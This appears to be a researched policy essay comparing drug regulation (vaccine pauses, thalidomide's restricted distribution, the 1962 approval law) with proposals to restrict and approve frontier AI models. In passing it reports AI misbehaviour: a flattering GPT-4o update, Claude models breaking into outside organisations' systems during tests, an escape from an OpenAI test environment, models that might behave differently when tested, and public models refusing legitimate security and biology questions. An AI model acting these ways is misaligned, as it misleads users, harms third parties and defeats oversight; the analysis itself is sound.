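The mRNA vaccines also carried a risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that mostly affected young men after their second dose. *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) estimated 39 to 47 cases per million second doses given to males aged 12 to 29, about six times the rate of Janssen clots among younger women. Yet in June 2021 the CDC's advisers kept the recommendation unchanged, and the FDA added a warning.

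The heart cases were much less deadly. CDC doctors had confirmed 323 cases among people under 30. Nearly all had gone to hospital, but none was known to have died. The vaccines also prevented more harm than they caused. Over 120 days, a million second doses would keep 560 young men and boys out of hospital, 138 of them out of intensive care, and prevent six deaths. The margin was narrower for boys aged 12 to 17, with 56 to 69 cases of myocarditis against 215 hospital admissions prevented. But American children had no other kind of vaccine to switch to, so a pause would have left them unprotected.

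Nordic countries could choose between two mRNA vaccines, and Moderna's seemed to carry a higher risk of myocarditis than Pfizer's. In October 2021 Sweden stopped giving Moderna's to people born in 1991 or later, and Finland stopped giving it to men under 30. Both used Pfizer's instead. *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Myocarditis in a Nordic Cohort Study*, which covered 23.1 million people, later supported these decisions, finding the highest risk among males aged 16 to 24 after a second dose of Moderna's.

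American policy became stricter as the benefit shrank. In June 2025 the FDA added a more specific warning to both vaccines, citing a rate of about 27 cases per million doses among males aged 12 to 24 who received the 2023–24 versions. That August it limited approval of the updated vaccines to people aged 65 and over and younger people at high risk from COVID-19. Officials argued that healthy younger people, most of whom already had some immunity, might gain little from another dose.

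### Did the pauses damage trust?

Public trust in both vaccines fell when regulators paused them. MacNeil and colleagues cite surveys in which Americans' willingness to take the Janssen vaccine fell from 49% before the pause to 19% a few days into it. In YouGov polls in March 2021, 55% of Germans called AstraZeneca's vaccine unsafe, up from 40% in February. These polls can't separate the effect of the pauses from the effect of the clots, which would have been in the news anyway.

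The evidence on how the pause affected vaccination in general is mixed. One American poll during the pause found that 40% of respondents were more likely to get vaccinated than a month earlier, and 36% reported no change. In another survey, about half of unvaccinated people said the pause had made them less likely to accept any COVID-19 vaccine. Mishra and Dexter (2024) tried to isolate the effect in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* with counterfactual questions, which ask people how they would have felt if events had gone differently. This approach is reasonable, but people may not know how they would have felt.

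Vaccination rates are no easier to interpret. American vaccinations peaked at more than 3 million a day in mid-April and then declined. Some commentators blamed the pause, but a decline was likely anyway because many of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already had a dose. Denmark dropped both the AstraZeneca and Janssen vaccines, yet by September 2021 more than 80% of Danes aged 12 and over had received two doses. This shows that a country can stop using a vaccine without ruining its vaccination programme, though Danes trusted their health authorities to begin with, and other countries might not have managed the same.

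### Who can stop an AI model?

The German regulator noticed seven cases of blood clots because doctors reported them to a central office. It could tell that seven was too many because it knew how many people had been vaccinated and roughly how often such clots occur anyway. Outsiders seldom have comparable numbers for AI. Suppose psychiatrists report seven patients who became delusional during long conversations with a chatbot. To judge whether the chatbot is to blame, a regulator would need to know how many people use it this way, which only the company may know, and how many of them would have become ill without it.

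Companies have made most of the decisions to stop or hold back a model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and encouraged bad decisions. Some testers had felt before release that something was off, but the company released the update because its other tests looked good. Withdrawing it caused little disruption because users went back to the previous version. A year later Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software.

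Governments have occasionally intervened. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children. Both countries restored access within weeks, after xAI promised safeguards. The blocks stopped people in those countries from using Grok but could not stop xAI from running it elsewhere. The EU's AI Act goes further and lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. American regulators have no comparable general power, and the White House order of June 2026 ruled out FDA-style approval, which regulators could have suspended.

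Switching to another model may also be less safe than switching vaccines. The AstraZeneca and Janssen vaccines both used a modified adenovirus, a common cause of colds, and both caused clots. The mRNA vaccines, which worked differently, did not cause clots. Rival AI companies train their models in similar ways, so a dangerous fault in one model may well be present in the others.

The main advantage of stopping an AI model is that it can be done quickly, but only while the company runs the model on its own computers. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall every copy. Regulators could not take back a vaccine dose either, but each dose endangered one person, usually for two or three weeks, whereas a downloaded model can cause harm for as long as anyone runs it.

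## Can a dangerous product be made acceptable by restricting who gets it?

A regulator that withdraws a product also takes it away from the people it helps. Restricted distribution can avoid this by supplying the product only to registered users under set conditions. It allowed thalidomide to go on sale in the United States in 1998, almost four decades after Frances Kelsey kept it off the market. In Brazil, looser control of the same drug led to more children with birth defects. AI companies now restrict access to some of their most dangerous models in a similar way. They can monitor their customers more closely than a pharmacist can, but they cannot stop a rival from releasing an equally capable model.

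### Why thalidomide came back

A few years after the disaster, a doctor, Jacob Sheskin, gave thalidomide as a sedative to a patient with erythema nodosum leprosum (ENL), an immune reaction that gives some people with leprosy a high fever, intense pain and lumps in the skin. The patient's symptoms and skin lesions cleared up within three days (Vianna, Lopez-Camelo and colleagues, 2011, *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*). Thalidomide doesn't kill the bacteria that cause leprosy, but it controlled this reaction better than any other drug of the 1960s, according to *A history of thalidomide in India*.

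The FDA approved thalidomide for ENL in July 1998. The following year, doctors reported on a trial in 84 patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Most had relapsed after intensive chemotherapy, and about a third responded to thalidomide. The FDA approved it for myeloma in 2006.

Grünenthal had sold the same molecule in 1957, but the balance of benefit and risk was different. A 65-year-old man whose myeloma has returned may have few other treatments left, and he can't become pregnant. The drug was acceptable for him as long as pregnant women did not get hold of it.

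### How a patient gets the drug

Celgene, which brought thalidomide to the American market, set up a programme called STEPS (System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety) to control who received it. The details have since changed, but the main parts remain. Only certified doctors may prescribe thalidomide and only certified pharmacists may dispense it, according to the label reproduced in NDCList's *Thalomid Capsule*. Every patient must also register, including women who cannot become pregnant and men, according to Hill Physicians, a Californian medical group.

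Suppose a 40-year-old woman with myeloma needs thalidomide. She first signs a form confirming that she understands the danger. At least four weeks before treatment, she starts using two methods of contraception, unless she commits to abstinence. The 2006 label, *Thalomid PI*, counted every sexually mature woman as able to become pregnant, whatever her age, unless she had had a hysterectomy or gone two years without a period.

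A woman who could become pregnant must take a pregnancy test before starting thalidomide. The 2004 label, *Thalomid PI*, required the test within 24 hours of the first dose and barred the doctor from writing a prescription without a written negative result. She repeats the test every week for the first four weeks, then every four weeks, or every two if her periods are irregular. Men taking thalidomide must use condoms with any woman who could become pregnant, even after a vasectomy, because semen carries the drug.

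The pharmacy gives the patient at most 28 days' supply, with no refills, so she has to see her doctor again each month. The programme for lenalidomide, a close chemical relative of thalidomide, also requires the pharmacist to get a confirmation number for each prescription. Lenalidomide REMS instructs the pharmacist to cancel that number and get a new one if more than 24 hours pass before the drug is dispensed.

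These rules back each other up. Contraception prevents most pregnancies, and the tests are meant to catch the failures before the patient gets the next packet of capsules. The monthly limit leaves few capsules at home if treatment stops.

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA a general power to impose this kind of arrangement. The agency can require a company to run a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS, when a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* links the law to a series of cases in which approved drugs turned out to have deadly side effects. Some REMS require only leaflets. But of the 63 drugs or classes of drugs that had a REMS by May 2023, 59 had stricter controls, such as patient registers or certified pharmacies, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions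 of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*. The paper also reports that government inspectors doubted in 2013 whether the programmes worked, and that the evidence since then has been mixed.

### Thalidomide births in Brazil

Brazil approved thalidomide for ENL, a complication of leprosy, in 1965 and uses much more of it than most countries because leprosy is still common there. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* (De Jesus, Santana and Leite, 2020) reports that detailed rules came only in the 1990s. By then the drug had harmed a second generation. Researchers identified 33 affected Brazilians born between 1969 and 1995, 20 of them in the 1980s.

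Some later victims were the children of women who had no prescription. In 2005 a woman whose husband was taking thalidomide for ENL took the drug without knowing she was pregnant. The next year a 17-year-old took tablets prescribed for her mother's myeloma and gave birth to twins with malformations. In a case recorded in 2010, a woman's treatment had stopped because she was not using contraception, but she took several tablets at home before she knew she was pregnant.

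In 2011 Brazil adopted rules for thalidomide much like the American ones, with accredited health centres, signed forms, contraception, pregnancy tests and a 30-day limit. Officials still learned of five pregnant women who took the drug between 2015 and 2018. Brazil lacked the means to check whether anyone followed the rules. The health ministry had not created the required national register of patients when de Jesus and colleagues wrote, and some health centres dispensed the drug without permission. A 2015 survey found that only 43% of primary health centres had a pharmacist in charge, and more than half of their pharmacies had no computer.

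Five pregnancies in four years may be an undercount, because mothers may not know what they took or be afraid to admit it. Vianna and colleagues looked for hidden cases by counting babies with the kinds of limb defect that thalidomide causes. The rate rose from 1.9 per 10,000 births in 1982–1999 to 3.1 in 2000–2008, when more of the drug was available. But several genetic conditions cause similar defects, and the increase was no longer clear when the researchers excluded specialist hospitals, where doctors send difficult pregnancies.

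The American programme had an easier task because few women who could become pregnant have multiple myeloma (Brown, Kesselheim and Sarpatwari, 2023, *Analysis of risk evaluation and mitigation strategies for teratogenic drugs*). In Brazil, about 70% of the tablets the ministry bought between 1998 and 2018 went to the leprosy programme, and leprosy often affects younger people. Even a perfect American record would therefore be weak evidence that the same rules could protect a younger population.

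### What the restrictions cost

Some of the burden on patients does little to improve safety. Brown and colleagues object that women with an intrauterine device had to use a second method of contraception, although doctors normally tell them they don't need one. Women could not rely on two barrier methods, such as a condom and a diaphragm. They needed a hormonal contraceptive or something more invasive, such as an intrauterine device or sterilisation. Hormonal contraceptives can cause blood clots, a particular worry with thalidomide, which carries its own boxed warning about clots. Frequent tests also take up patients' time and cost them money.

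The most dangerous drugs don't always have the strictest rules. Mycophenolate, a drug for transplant patients, causes miscarriages and birth defects, and many people also take it for lupus, an unapproved use. Yet its programme recommended contraception and pregnancy tests without requiring them.

Restricted distribution also gave drug companies a way to keep out competitors. A company that wants to sell a generic copy needs samples of the original drug to compare it with. Normally it can buy them from a wholesaler, but if distribution is restricted, it may have to ask the original maker, which has a commercial incentive to refuse.

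Generic companies accused Celgene of doing this with thalidomide, and one of them, Mylan, sued. An article published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, defended Celgene, noting that Mylan had declined to provide information Celgene had asked for and that Celgene was worried about lawsuits. That worry had some basis, since a careless rival could have caused another birth defect and revived the drug's old reputation. But Celgene would have lost sales even to a careful rival, so it was badly placed to judge whether Mylan would be careful.

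The problem was not limited to one drug. The FDA published a list of 164 inquiries from generic companies about access to 52 drugs, and Celgene was among the companies that drew the most inquiries, according to Citeline's *REMS Abuse Website*. A 2014 study estimated that such tactics cost the United States $5.4 billion a year, but the generic drug industry's trade association sponsored the study, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law already barred companies from using a REMS to block or delay generics, but the Congressional Research Service's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS) and Generic Drugs* describes generic companies that still could not get samples after the FDA had written letters on their behalf.

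In December 2019 Congress passed the CREATES Act, which lets a generic company sue for samples. Celgene (2017) had told a House subcommittee that an earlier version of the bill was not the right way to provide them. The Act addresses the safety objection by leaving the decision to the FDA, which must authorise the generic company before it can obtain samples of a tightly controlled drug. When Citeline published *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline*, the agency had issued 60 authorisations and denied only two, which suggests that safety was seldom a good reason to refuse.

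### Vetted access to AI models

AI companies began with simple identity checks. In April 2025, an analyst noted that OpenAI's new check verified the organisation and not each user (IT Brew, 2025).

The programmes of 2026 are much stricter. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that April and offered it to launch partners including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase (listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*), and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more organisations. By then the first group had found over 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

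Anthropic now offers the same model to two groups of customers with different restrictions, much as thalidomide has different rules for different patients. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 share an underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organisations can use Mythos for such work.

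OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has a basic tier, Blue, and a more permissive one, Red. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed its Astra model because of the hacking ability it found in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI has since released Astra with its standard safeguards, which it relaxes only for organisations in the Red tier. For biology, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised model for organisations that do legitimate research of public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved staff.

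The table compares the thalidomide rules with the two cybersecurity programmes described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

| | Thalidomide in the US | Anthropic's programme | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must register | Doctors, pharmacies and patients | Organisations; individuals for the lowest of three tiers | Organisations and individuals |
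| Main checks | Contraception and pregnancy tests | Identity; proof of security work for higher tiers | Identity and legal declarations |
| Limits | 28 days' supply | 75 or 25 users in the higher tiers | Approved uses only |
| Follow-up | Monthly visit | Stored records of use, with some exceptions | Monitoring of use |
| Who sets the rules | The maker, with FDA approval | Anthropic | OpenAI |

The last row matters because an AI company could also refuse access to a competitor, as Celgene did, or to a researcher who wants to check its safety claims, and no equivalent of the CREATES Act would help them. For most applicants the company's decision is final, though governments have some influence. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier together with the US government. In 2026 the government used export controls to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5,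 and later allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again.

Restrictions on frontier AI also hinder honest users. Axios reported that frontier models often refused to help security staff who were trying to defend their own systems. Anthropic acknowledged that its public Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. After a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

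### Would the restrictions hold?

An AI company can supervise its users in a way that a pharmacist can't. A patient takes her capsules home, where a relative may find them, whereas a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI sends each request to a model the company controls, so the company can look for misuse and cut off access at once. Unauthorised people can still get in. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 a small group, including someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, gained access to Mythos Preview without permission. They were reportedly not using it for attacks, but they had used it since its release and still had access when the story broke.

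Theft of the model itself would be far worse. A thief with its weights, the numbers that training produces, could copy them without limit and remove the safeguards, whereas a stolen box of thalidomide holds a fixed number of capsules.

A restricted model's dangerous abilities may spread without theft if another company builds a similar model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected rivals to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. About a month later, Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos (Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026)). With only ten attempts each, this difference is weak evidence that Mythos is more capable.

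The AI Security Institute estimated that the best models anyone can download matched the hacking ability that leading closed models had shown four to seven months earlier, The Decoder reported. It cautioned that this did not show whether they would also match the more recent jump made by Mythos and GPT-5.5. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought the argument over restricting Mythos was already pointless.

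That goes too far for cybersecurity, where even a short delay is useful. If a hospital's software supplier finds a flaw with Mythos and fixes it in May, a criminal who downloads an equally good model in September can't use that flaw. How much the delay helps depends on how fast people fix flaws, and Anthropic describes checking and fixing them as the bottleneck. There are fewer quick fixes for biological threats. A few months' warning of a new one might help scientists start on a vaccine, but they could not protect a whole population in that time. Restrictions on models' biological abilities would have to last for years, as thalidomide's have, and every capable developer would have to keep them.

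Even then, checking customers would protect only against dangerous customers. Thalidomide's rules also protect someone who never registered, the unborn child, but a doctor can do that by testing and advising the mother. Checking a security firm cannot protect all the strangers whose computers its AI might attack. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations during security tests (Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026)). Nine days earlier, OpenAI had reported an escape from one of its own test environments. A stricter list of approved customers would not have prevented any of these incidents, because the people using the models were still testing them.

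## Should frontier AI need approval before release, as drugs do?

Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that a drug works and wait for FDA approval before selling it. Economists disagree about whether this rule has helped patients more than it has hurt them by delaying good drugs. A similar rule for frontier AI would be harder to run, because nobody can yet measure a model's worst risks well. The White House considered such a rule in May 2026 but settled for a voluntary review in June. By December, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

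### What changed in 1962

Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide under the 1938 law, which already required a safety review but let a company start selling if the FDA did not respond within 60 days. Senator Estes Kefauver wanted tighter control of the industry and lower drug prices, but could not get enough votes until the thalidomide story broke. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that Congress then dropped most of his measures on price competition and passed the ones on safety and effectiveness.

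The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962 required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, whereas previously they could sell it if the agency did not object in time. The amendments gave the agency 180 days to decide. Companies had to show that a drug worked, using controlled studies that compare treated patients with similar untreated ones, and had to report side effects after approval. Researchers had to get patients' consent before giving them an experimental drug, unless a doctor thought that asking was impractical or bad for the patient.

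Several of these rules addressed failings in Merrell's American trial of thalidomide. The effectiveness rule addressed a different problem, since thalidomide did help people sleep.

### Did the law keep good drugs off the market?

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to work out how much the 1962 law had reduced the number of new drugs. He used figures from before 1962 to estimate how that number depended on the size of the market, then projected how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law. He projected about 41 a year, but companies introduced about 16, 61% fewer.

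A shortfall does no harm if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman estimated what patients gained by avoiding ineffective drugs and compared it with what they lost by missing effective ones. He concluded that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre at the University of Chicago. Part of his evidence was that doctors had not abandoned the drugs of the 1950s any faster than later ones. If many of the 1950s drugs had turned out not to work, doctors would have abandoned them faster.

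That evidence rests on the assumption that doctors can tell whether a drug works by using it. The FDA later reviewed the drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 30%) ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of them for years. If 30% of Peltzman's 41 expected drugs were also ineffective, the law could have removed 12 of them each year without hurting anyone. That would explain about half of the 25 missing drugs. The estimate is rough, because the FDA counted products and Peltzman counted new chemical substances.

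The number of new drugs had also begun to fall before the law passed. Britain did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971, yet its companies also got fewer new drugs out of their research during the 1960s. The American decline was steeper, so the law probably caused some of it. But Peltzman's 61% looks like too high an estimate of the good drugs lost.

In *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, an article in a Cato Institute magazine, Hooper and Henderson (2024) take Peltzman's figure at face value and suggest that patients may have about 60% fewer good new drugs. They would keep some safety checks but drop the requirement to prove effectiveness. They argue that doctors and patients test drugs every day, and that more than a fifth of American outpatient prescriptions are already for uses the FDA has not approved. They also report that the cost of developing a drug, adjusted for inflation, rose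 from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion in the 2000s and early 2010s. But the law's basic requirement hardly changed over those decades, so it can't by itself explain most of that fourteenfold rise.

Their argument has a larger gap. They concede that when a patient takes a drug and recovers, nobody knows whether the drug was responsible. Controlled trials are designed to answer that question, and they also catch harms. Merck was trying to show a benefit when it ran both of the trials that exposed the danger of Vioxx. If the company had stood to gain nothing by proving that its drug worked, it would have had less reason to run them.

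Casey Mulligan, another Chicago economist, returned to Peltzman's question with two newer cases. When the FDA made it easier to sell generic drugs, companies had less incentive to invent new ones, but patients gained more from lower prices than they lost from reduced innovation. He also estimated that half a year's delay in approving COVID-19 vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars, even though the process was unusually fast. He added that people waiting for an approved product may turn to untested remedies outside the FDA's control, a harm that earlier studies had missed.

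The trillion-dollar figure shows how expensive delay can be in a pandemic, when every week of waiting kills people and closes businesses. It is a poor guide to the harm from delaying a new sleeping pill. Some of the delay was also needed for trials, without which fewer people might have agreed to be vaccinated.

### Why deaths from delay are hard to see

Suppose a new heart drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and cause 50. If the FDA approves it, 50 families may blame the drug, and Congress may ask the agency why it approved the drug. If the FDA waits a year, 950 more people will die on balance, but doctors will attribute the deaths to heart disease, and most of the families will never learn that a drug could have helped. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to wait.

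Critics of the FDA call people who die waiting for a drug's approval its "invisible graveyard". Their usual example is beta blockers, a group of heart drugs. The FDA approved one of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article against AI licensing in the newsletter Out of Control. The article cites estimates that delays to such drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Doctors named the general pattern of later approval in the US the "drug lag".

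People waiting for a drug can sometimes campaign for faster access. In 1988, more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental treatments. The patients knew they were ill and which drugs they wanted. Most people who would benefit from a delayed AI model can't know that they are missing out, because nobody can say in advance who would get a better diagnosis or a new medicine.

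However, deaths from approved products can be just as hard to see. Vioxx probably caused tens of thousands of heart attacks, but doctors could not tell which ones. Regulators who count only identifiable victims will underestimate the harm from both approving dangerous products and keeping useful ones off the market.

### Where AI fails the conditions for approval

Carpenter and Ezell ask what makes approval workable for drugs and whether frontier AI has the same features. They take no position on whether approval is the best way to regulate drugs.

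A regulator needs a definite product to approve. A drug is the same molecule in every packet, so the FDA can pool results from thousands of patients. An AI company can change a model after release, as OpenAI did when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, and customers can train it further or connect it to other software. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval, and whether Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards, are one product or two.

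Approval at release may come too late for frontier AI. A drug shelved after failing its trials seldom hurts anyone, but a thief could steal and use a model that its developer never released.

The regulator must also be able to measure the risks. AI companies rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that banks undergo, which cover only problems somebody has imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A pill also has the same effect whether or not anyone is testing it, but training may produce a model that behaves well in tests and differently in use.

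Drug regulators know when a trial takes place because a company needs permission to start one. An AI company can test a model privately and withhold the results, much as polio vaccine makers in 1955 sent the government no records of the lots they threw away. Inspectors could help, but AI has far fewer than the 60,000 or more examiners who oversee American banks. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish testing drugs already on sale. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they owed.

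Finally, somebody has to enforce the ban on unapproved products. Doctors, pharmacists and insurers do much of this for drugs. AI has no equivalent groups, but training a frontier model takes so much computing power that governments could look for training runs in large data centres. Enforcement becomes harder if training gets cheaper, if small groups find ways to improve models that others have trained, or if companies move to countries with weaker rules.

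Carpenter and Ezell think the worst obstacles to requiring approval are enforcement and the lack of good measures of catastrophic risk. They expect that regulators could learn how to overcome these through lighter rules, such as a duty to report tests. Drug regulation developed this way between 1906 and 1962, although disasters prompted much of the progress. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a severe enough AI disaster might leave no chance to learn from it.

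### Proof of benefit and approval before training

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) objects that AI policy focuses on harm and takes the benefits for granted. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, which an AI regulator could not do without evidence of the benefits. The paper also credits the FDA with producing knowledge, because companies had to study how their drugs worked in order to sell them. The same pressure might make AI less opaque.

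Hooper and Henderson might reply that users can judge the benefit for themselves, as someone who drafts letters with a chatbot can. But AI Now points out that the buyer of an AI system is often a hospital or an employer, which uses it on other people. A patient can't tell whether the software that read her scan is any good, and may not know the hospital used it.

A company can feasibly prove the benefit of software that has one job. For example, the seller of a scan reader could show that doctors who use it find more tumours. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no single claim to test, so AI Now would apply FDA-style rules mainly to finished applications. That makes sense for hospitals but leaves out the main worry about frontier models, that they have dangerous abilities before anyone builds an application. AI Now suggests that regulators address this danger by borrowing from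 financial rules on systemic risk.

*Certified Safe (2024)* sets out a way to regulate the models themselves, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The scheme would apply to any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation.

The developer would need a permit before training begins. To get one, it would describe the model, predict what it will be able to do, and agree to safety and security measures. The regulator and developer would draw up requirements for release, and an experiment to check each one, while the regulator monitors the training. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer may deploy it and what precautions must continue.

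Starting before training addresses the risk of theft, and comparing predictions with results would show how well the developer understands its own model. But the plan works only if someone can write the list of requirements and design reliable experiments, and *Certified Safe* lists both among its main unsolved problems. Aircraft certification can also fail. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI regulator that knew less than the developers would be tempted to rely on them in the same way.

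### From "just like an FDA drug" to a voluntary review

Some AI companies asked for licensing early on. AI Now quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling a Senate hearing that he would create an agency with the power to license AI development above a certain scale and to withdraw those licences.

The Trump administration had opposed such ideas until Kevin Hassett said in May 2026 that models should be "proven safe" before release, like drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, soon promised that the president would empower innovators, "not bureaucracy". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that technology companies also objected. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that President Trump postponed an order on AI and security on 21 May, the day he was due to sign it, because he disliked parts of it.

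The main dispute was over how long the government could have a new model before other trusted partners received it. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order printed in the Federal Register, lets a developer ask the government to assess a model's hacking ability in classified tests. If the ability is high enough, the developer may give officials early access and work with them to choose which organisations get the model next. Taking part is voluntary, and the order may not be used to create a licence requirement. It does not provide for tests of other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

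Officials have had more influence in practice. They suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls. They also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6, according to a CNBC report reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models (2026)*. CNBC's sources said the administration now decides which companies can use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The denial may be legally correct, but a company that has seen the government shut down a model will hesitate to refuse its requests.

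Drug regulators can veto a product that fails their tests, and the company can find out which standard it missed. This arrangement separates the tests from the veto. The June order provides only tests, and when the government had a veto through export controls, there was no published test for developers to pass. Officials finalised the testing framework in August, but it was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

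The administration also has a nonbinding accord with frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On 3 December the two sides set deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Auditors may find problems, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to stop a release.

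### Which bills would work like drug approval?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to the 1962 drug law because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models.

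The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally, a check that is unnecessary in drug regulation. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of these provisions would take effect after 18 months, although the secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

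Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is looser and sets no binding federal safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that an earlier version left developers to decide whether to release dangerous models. That version, *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A regulator could use that definition to decide which harms matter but would still need a way to estimate how likely they are.

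Anthropic has circulated a weaker bill. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The government would have to convince a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's draft would therefore put the burden of proof on the government, rather than on the company as drug law does, for a kind of risk that nobody can measure well.

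| Measure | Who tests | What can stop a release | Test plus veto? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Government, if the developer agrees | Nothing in the order | No, voluntary review |
| December accord | Auditors hired by developers | Nothing binding | No, voluntary audit |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | A court, if the government proves imminent catastrophe | Weak veto |
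| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | A government block | Partly, without binding standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Government standards or a block by the Commerce Secretary | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Lack of approval | Yes |
| *Certified Safe* | Developer, with the regulator checking | Lack of approval, before training or release | Yes |

None of the three bills in Congress, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would require a developer to prove that its model has any benefit. Even the strictest bill would therefore resemble drug law without the effectiveness requirement, which is roughly the system Hooper and Henderson want for drugs.

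### Speed, speech, incumbents and China

Opponents of approval say it would be far too slow. *Out of Control* points out that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while many AI models last only 10 to 15 months. However, most of a drug's development time goes to research and trials, and much of the testing of an AI model takes days or weeks. For a model that stays current for a year, a 30-day review would take up 8% of its useful life, and a 180-day review like the one in the 1962 law would take up about half. People can also keep using the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the improvement, whereas patients waiting for the first treatment for a disease have no such substitute.

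A thirty-day review may be long enough to test whether a model can break into a computer network, but it is too short to show how talking to the model for a year affects people.

Another objection concerns free speech. AI models produce text, and Out of Control argues that requiring approval before release looks like prior restraint, a form of censorship that American courts rarely allow. Courts might agree in part. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but also said that judges should consider what the code can do. A law that blocked models that can attack a power grid would have a better chance than one that blocked models for their political opinions, which would probably fail. AI Now suggests that free speech concerns may also make it safer to regulate the sale of AI than its marketing.

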